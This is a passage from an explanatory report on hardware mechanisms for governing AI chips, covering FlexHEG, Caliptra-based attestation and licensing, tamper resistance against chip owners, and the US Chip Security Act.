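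A cheat could still stop at the cap, export the half-trained model, and bring it back disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor certify, by hash, that all large inputs are genuine data. Another option is to delay outside data. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in successive runs would take at least 30 months (ten runs need only nine delays between them, so 27 may be closer). This would slow cheating a lot but wouldn't stop someone willing to wait.

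Compute is unusually easy to add up, but enforcing a rule about training methods, such as a ban on reinforcement learning above some scale, requires a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of such records a second, so a cluster of a million chips would produce 10 gigabytes a second, too much for one device to store. The secure processors would have to split the analysis among themselves, and Petrie and Aarne say this approach needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

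If the parties only want verification, the secure processor can sign a statement such as "this model used less than X FLOP", which the developer can show to others without revealing the exact figure. For enforcement, the secure processor blocks any operation that would take the total FLOP over a cap. This works even on owners who don't fear punishment, and they don't have to report anything. But enforcement is harder to build, because the regulator has to write software in advance that judges every workload anyone might run, and a mistake stops legitimate work. Verification is easier because a developer can rearrange an unusual workload until it is easy to check.

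### Changing the rules and connecting the chips

Someone has to be able to update the rules, and whoever can update them controls the chips, so FlexHEG would require a quorum to approve each update. The secure processor hashes the proposed firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorized parties, and installs the update only if at least *k* of the *n* parties have signed. With five states and *k* = 4, any two can block an update, so three can't impose a rule on the other two. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update could change the list of signatories.

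Owners might not install a stricter rule. To prevent this, chips would need a new license every few months, and each license would state the oldest firmware version allowed. But if renewing licenses also required four of five signatures, two states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip could always return to a fallback version of the firmware that only limits cluster size. This would protect owners from the signatories, but if someone found a security hole in the fallback version, nobody could patch it without the owners' cooperation.

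The receipts and cluster limits also depend on encrypted links, since otherwise an owner could alter messages on their way between chips. Each secure processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends it only to approved recipients, so the approvals determine who can join a cluster. Petrie and colleagues estimated the cost for an H100 from its NVLink traffic:

(900 × 10^9 bytes a second × 60 operations per byte) / (1.98 × 10^15 operations a second) ≈ 3%

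The estimate covers encryption without authentication, the step that detects altered messages. With authentication included, Petrie and Aarne still get about 3%. They estimate an overhead of 11% for encrypting all memory traffic and 0.5% for encrypting only traffic to the wider network. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they suggest that encryption wouldn't make flexHEG's overhead prohibitive.

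Prototypes have covered much less than the full design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit made of off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, which wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Power readings are hard to fake without physical changes and can help identify the type of workload, but a device that only measures power isn't an interlock. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version, with deployment in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

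### How much of this could Caliptra do?

Caliptra could supply the identity and attestation functions in all of these proposals. The parts that measure or restrict the AI chip's work would be new.

| Proposal | What Caliptra supplies | What others would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A key unique to the chip and signed replies to random numbers | Trusted servers near the chips and a fast route from the network to Caliptra |
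| Operating license | Chip identity, firmware signature checks, rollback protection, attestation | A license check, a usage meter or secure clock, a record of used licenses, a way to halt the AI chip |
| Fixed set | Certificates that chips can use to identify one another | Encrypted links, bandwidth limits, a check on total cluster size |
| FlexHEG | Chip identity, measured boot, attestation, key handling | The interlock, a much faster processor, receipts, quorum updates, high-speed encryption, the enclosure |

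CNAS's security module is the closest match to Caliptra, because Caliptra's version 2 subsystem already controls which firmware the chip may use. An expiring license would keep that firmware up to date, which rollback protection doesn't do because a chip that never receives an update can't detect that a newer version exists.

Quorum updates fit Caliptra less well, because its boot code checks only for the manufacturer's signature and sometimes the owner's. A chipmaker could write firmware that requires four out of five signatures to change a rule, but it could later sign a version without that requirement. Attestation would reveal the change only once the chip was already running the new version. To prevent this, the chipmaker would have to build the quorum requirement into the boot code before manufacture.

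Petrie and colleagues list Caliptra, OpenTitan and TROPIC01, a chip from the company Tropic Square, as open-source alternatives for the secure processor. CNAS's summary of its report doesn't name any of the three. Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate chip because outsiders would find it easier to audit than a processor buried in a closed AI chip, and because it could be reused with different AI chips. They acknowledge the serious drawback that someone could intercept AI chips before the secure processor is attached. Pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip works only with its own secure processor, might prevent this.

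Petrie and Aarne are more open to putting the secure processor on the same chip, where its signals are harder to tamper with and nobody can divert the AI chip without taking the processor too. They suggest making it a separate open-source block that outsiders can audit, as Caliptra already is. The disadvantage is the delay, since they estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Having Caliptra on the chip already might shorten the first stage a little, but the chipmaker would still have to design the interlock, and the old chips would still have to become obsolete.

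## Can the mechanism resist the chip's owner, and can the owner trust it?

Companies mostly use roots of trust to protect themselves. A cloud provider wants to know that no thief, careless supplier or malicious customer has altered its servers' firmware, and it has no reason to attack its own chips. When a government uses the same root of trust to detect smuggling or forbidden training, the owner may be the attacker. The owner has physical access to the chip, can buy spares to practice on, and may have months to work.

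How much this matters depends on the owner. CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An American cloud company reporting its own training runs is probably a minimal adversary, which might cut corners but won't hire a laboratory to take its GPUs apart. A state that signs a treaty and plans to cheat is a covert adversary, and will attack the chips only if it expects not to be caught. Someone running smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors is an open adversary. Proof of tampering is no use against this kind of owner, so the hardware itself has to withstand attack.

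### What Caliptra's designers planned for

For the most valuable secrets, Caliptra's designers assume the attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. They also assume that a physical attacker can reach every pin and port, disturb the power supply, heat or freeze the package, and measure the chip's electrical and electromagnetic signals.

CHIPS Alliance puts any attack that involves opening the package out of scope for Caliptra, along with physical design countermeasures, certification and security at the factory. Defenses against fault injection (deliberately causing errors while the chip runs) and against reading secrets from power use are only a "strong recommendation". Two chips with the same Caliptra design could therefore differ a lot in how well they resist their owners.

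This is a reasonable boundary for a block that many companies will put into many products. It works well against a minimal adversary. A covert adversary would have to damage the package to get past it, which an inspector might notice, but an open adversary can remove the lid without needing to hide the damage.

A security audit also gives some evidence of how well the designers met their own goals. Microsoft had the security firm NCC Group audit Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported 26 findings after 30 person-days of testing. The auditors rated none critical, two high-risk and 13 informational. The Caliptra team fixed everything except one informational item, whose risk it accepted.

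One high-risk flaw was in the code that checks firmware signatures. A malicious chip around Caliptra could have presented a clean image for checking and then had Caliptra load a different one. The other flaw let a command in one part of the attestation system change the key used in another, so a device could send a certificate for one key and a signature made with another.

The auditors' comments on fault injection matter more for governance. At the time, Caliptra defended against it only in software, and not in all the critical functions. The team added protections during the audit, but the auditors warned that software can only lower an attacker's success rate, and that someone who keeps the device can try repeatedly until an attempt works. A regulator has to assume that a chip's owner will have that much time, though a cloud provider can reasonably hope that an intruder won't. The auditors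 recommended hardware sensors that react to abnormal voltage or timing.

The audit predates version 1.0, so it doesn't cover the version 2 subsystem, and it didn't test a finished chip. The auditors couldn't review all of the hundreds of code blocks in the firmware that bypass the Rust programming language's memory-safety checks, although they judged Caliptra's memory safety to be quite strong overall.

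In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers with physical access to commercial hardware defeated its attestation. A chip's signed reply is therefore weak evidence if a capable owner has physical access to the chip. Location verification is very vulnerable because it depends on the key staying in the chip. Shavit's scheme is less affected because it already sends inspectors to handle the chips. An operating license can still work after a chip's identity key is stolen, because the chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key, but an attacker can defeat the license by making the chip skip that check.

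### Seals, enclosures and thousands of locks

The cheapest defense is tamper-evident packaging. It can work against a covert adversary if inspectors can visit with little warning and know what an undisturbed package looks like. For example, they might photograph a random pattern in each seal at installation and check the seal against the photo later. An inspector may still arrive months after a forbidden run has finished, so the seal is mainly a deterrent.

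FlexHEG's protection is meant to work without an inspector. Its tamper-responsive enclosure would erase the keys if it detected an intrusion, but this isn't always enough, because a thief might still want a working GPU with no identity. The design therefore includes self-disablement, which permanently stops the AI chip from working.

Similar enclosures already protect the devices that banks use to store keys. The strictest level of the US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3 level 4, requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets inside. But bank devices run fairly cool, while an H100 can draw 700 watts, so coolant or a large metal heat path has to pass through the enclosure. An attacker might get in through any of these openings.

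False alarms could also be expensive. Suppose a data center has 100,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, and one enclosure in a thousand triggers by mistake each year. The owner would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. The owner might be able to absorb that, but an earthquake or a cooling failure could set off thousands of enclosures at once. If the enclosure only erased the chip's keys, the manufacturer could restore them after an inspection and the owner would keep the chip. But a smuggler would also have an intact chip to experiment on.

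Nobody knows how such an enclosure would hold up against attack by a state. Passing a certification test means that a product met the laboratory's requirements, not that it would survive years of work by an intelligence agency with hundreds of samples. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

A firmware lock may have a single point of failure, so Petrie has since proposed embedding thousands of small security blocks in the AI chip's own circuitry (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025). Each block generates a random number, checks that a license contains that number and carries a valid signature, and stops the chip from working if the check fails.

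An attacker who disables one block gains very little, because the others still work. The blocks need only a public key to check a signature, so they contain no secret key to steal. The attacker would probably have to make delicate physical changes all over the chip and repeat the work on each additional chip. For a smuggler who wants to use 10,000 GPUs, the cost per chip matters more than whether a laboratory can break one.

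This looks like the most promising answer to an open adversary, but it works only as an off-switch and can't prove to a distant verifier what a chip computed or where it is. The blocks also have to be designed into future chips, so they do nothing for existing ones, and the company designing the chip could leave a way around them.

### What does an open design prove?

The owner also has reason to distrust the mechanism, because a government that can disable a chip or make it report on its work could misuse that power. A buyer in a rival country will expect such misuse. Open-source hardware is supposed to ease this distrust, and the NCC audit suggests it does, since outside reviewers working from public code found a way around the signature check while the team could still fix it.

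A buyer can't tell from the source code what the factory put in the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written for blockchain applications, makes this point about trusted execution environments (TEEs). It describes current TEEs as insecure against physical attack and dependent on an honest manufacturer, and proposes combining open hardware with imaging of the finished chips.

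The buyer could image a random sample of chips, taking each one apart layer by layer and comparing the pictures with the published design. If the factory altered 1% of the chips, scanning 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it altered 0.1%, the buyer would need to scan about 3,000. Scanning destroys the chip, so sampling gets expensive for AI accelerators, which favors a small, separate secure processor. A change that doesn't show up in the images would go undetected however many chips the buyer scanned.

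The rest of the chip is a harder problem than Caliptra itself. In the arrangement Caliptra supported in 2023, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware. Kisliakov and colleagues pointed out that this other part was the real root of the chip's measurements, and Caliptra couldn't check it. They urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware. Even with that change, a closed accelerator with billions of transistors could contain a hidden function that never involves Caliptra. FlexHEG's interlock would help with this.

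Publishing the design also doesn't prevent misuse of the signing keys. A chipmaker can sign malicious firmware, and whoever holds its certificate key can certify a "chip" that exists only in software. A *k*-of-*n* rule like the one flexHEG proposes for updates would stop any single company or government from doing either. For certificates, the signatories would also need people at the factory, because a signature from someone who never saw the chip adds little assurance.

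Buyers can also divide their trust between suppliers. Each server could have one secure processor made in the United States and another made in China, with verifiers accepting a report only if both have signed it. A false report would then require collusion or a successful attack on both. Requiring both processors is much less attractive for enforcement, because if both have to approve before the AI chip runs, either country can turn it off.

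These remedies are expensive, and nobody has combined them in an AI chip. A public design and an audit may be enough for an ally that already trusts the chipmaker. But one small open-source block would give China little reason to accept an otherwise closed American GPU.

### Back doors, kill switches and surveillance

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a GPU the company made for the Chinese market. A few days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

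CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs neither back doors nor secret monitoring. The user makes a claim about a chip, and the hardware helps someone else check it. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one on kill switches, because a regulator that can decline to renew a chip's license has the power to turn the chip off. Publishing the rules for renewal would make abuse easier to see but wouldn't remove that power.

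FlexHEG's designers tried to limit that power in two ways. The secure processor may not report anything, including signed statements, without the owner's permission. An owner could still face pressure to give it, for example if a government made permission a condition of buying more chips. The fallback firmware protects owners if the parties who approve updates turn hostile, but only owners who can manage with small clusters, which a frontier developer can't.

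The security researcher Chris Rohlf has objected that such mechanisms give attackers a new target. This seems right for licenses and self-disablement. Someone who stole a regulator's key, blocked renewals or learned to trigger the enclosures could shut down a country's data centers. CNAS recommends government red-teaming, bug bounties and a public prize for finding flaws before anyone relies on the mechanisms in hostile settings. These would reduce the risk, but a bug that disables every chip is still worse than one that misreports a few. The objection is weaker for location checks, because failing one doesn't by itself stop a chip from working.

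The records that location checks produce are sensitive, because anyone who holds the replies from a data center knows roughly how many chips it has and where they are. Caliptra helps only a little. A new owner can give a chip a fresh identity that isn't linked to the previous owner's, but the birth identity stays the same, and the manufacturer can recognize it.

Trade associations mostly argue about feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could track the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the staff put nothing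 in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

A letter from trade associations asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. It adds that prototype location checks already run on H100s. These prototypes are good evidence that the checks work when the owner cooperates, but not that they would withstand an owner who attacks the chip.

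### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chips from reaching China illegally. Foster's original plan went further, and he told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from booting without a proper export license. The Act has since become a fairly flexible tracking bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extends the deadline for location verification from 180 days to one year.

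The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported. In June, its sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, put forward would work as follows:

- Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department reports on which security mechanisms it plans to require.
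- Within a year, it requires exported data-center AI chips to have a mechanism for reliably checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them.
- The mechanism can be periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, or location pings through a trusted server. Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies.
- Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

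"Attestation" here means that a company vouches for its chips, which doesn't necessarily involve cryptography. An exporter might therefore comply without using a root of trust.

The amendment responds to several of the industry's objections. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States, and it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing, location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. Read literally, it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them either, so a cautious buyer might want stronger wording. Commerce can also waive the amendment's requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules are plentiful.

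The first round of rules would do little about an owner who tampers with chips. Commerce would have two years to study anti-tampering methods, including the cost of defeating them at scale, and then up to two more years to require better mechanisms. If the law passes in December 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

The audits have a simpler weakness, which is that an owner who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls the audits "periodic", as does Huizenga's amendment, and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the problem is plain from the text, and Commerce could fix it when it writes the rules.

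Staffing may also be a constraint. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate lists their tasks as writing rules, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Companies would presumably do most of the checking.

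The bill wasn't yet law as of December 4, 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, called his approval the last one needed and expected the full package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good, though its final wording may differ from Huizenga's amendment. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

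NVIDIA has started tracking chips before the law requires it. On November 30, it said that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes as a free tool. NVIDIA can require this of its customers by contract, but smugglers aren't bound by such a contract and can decline to install the software.
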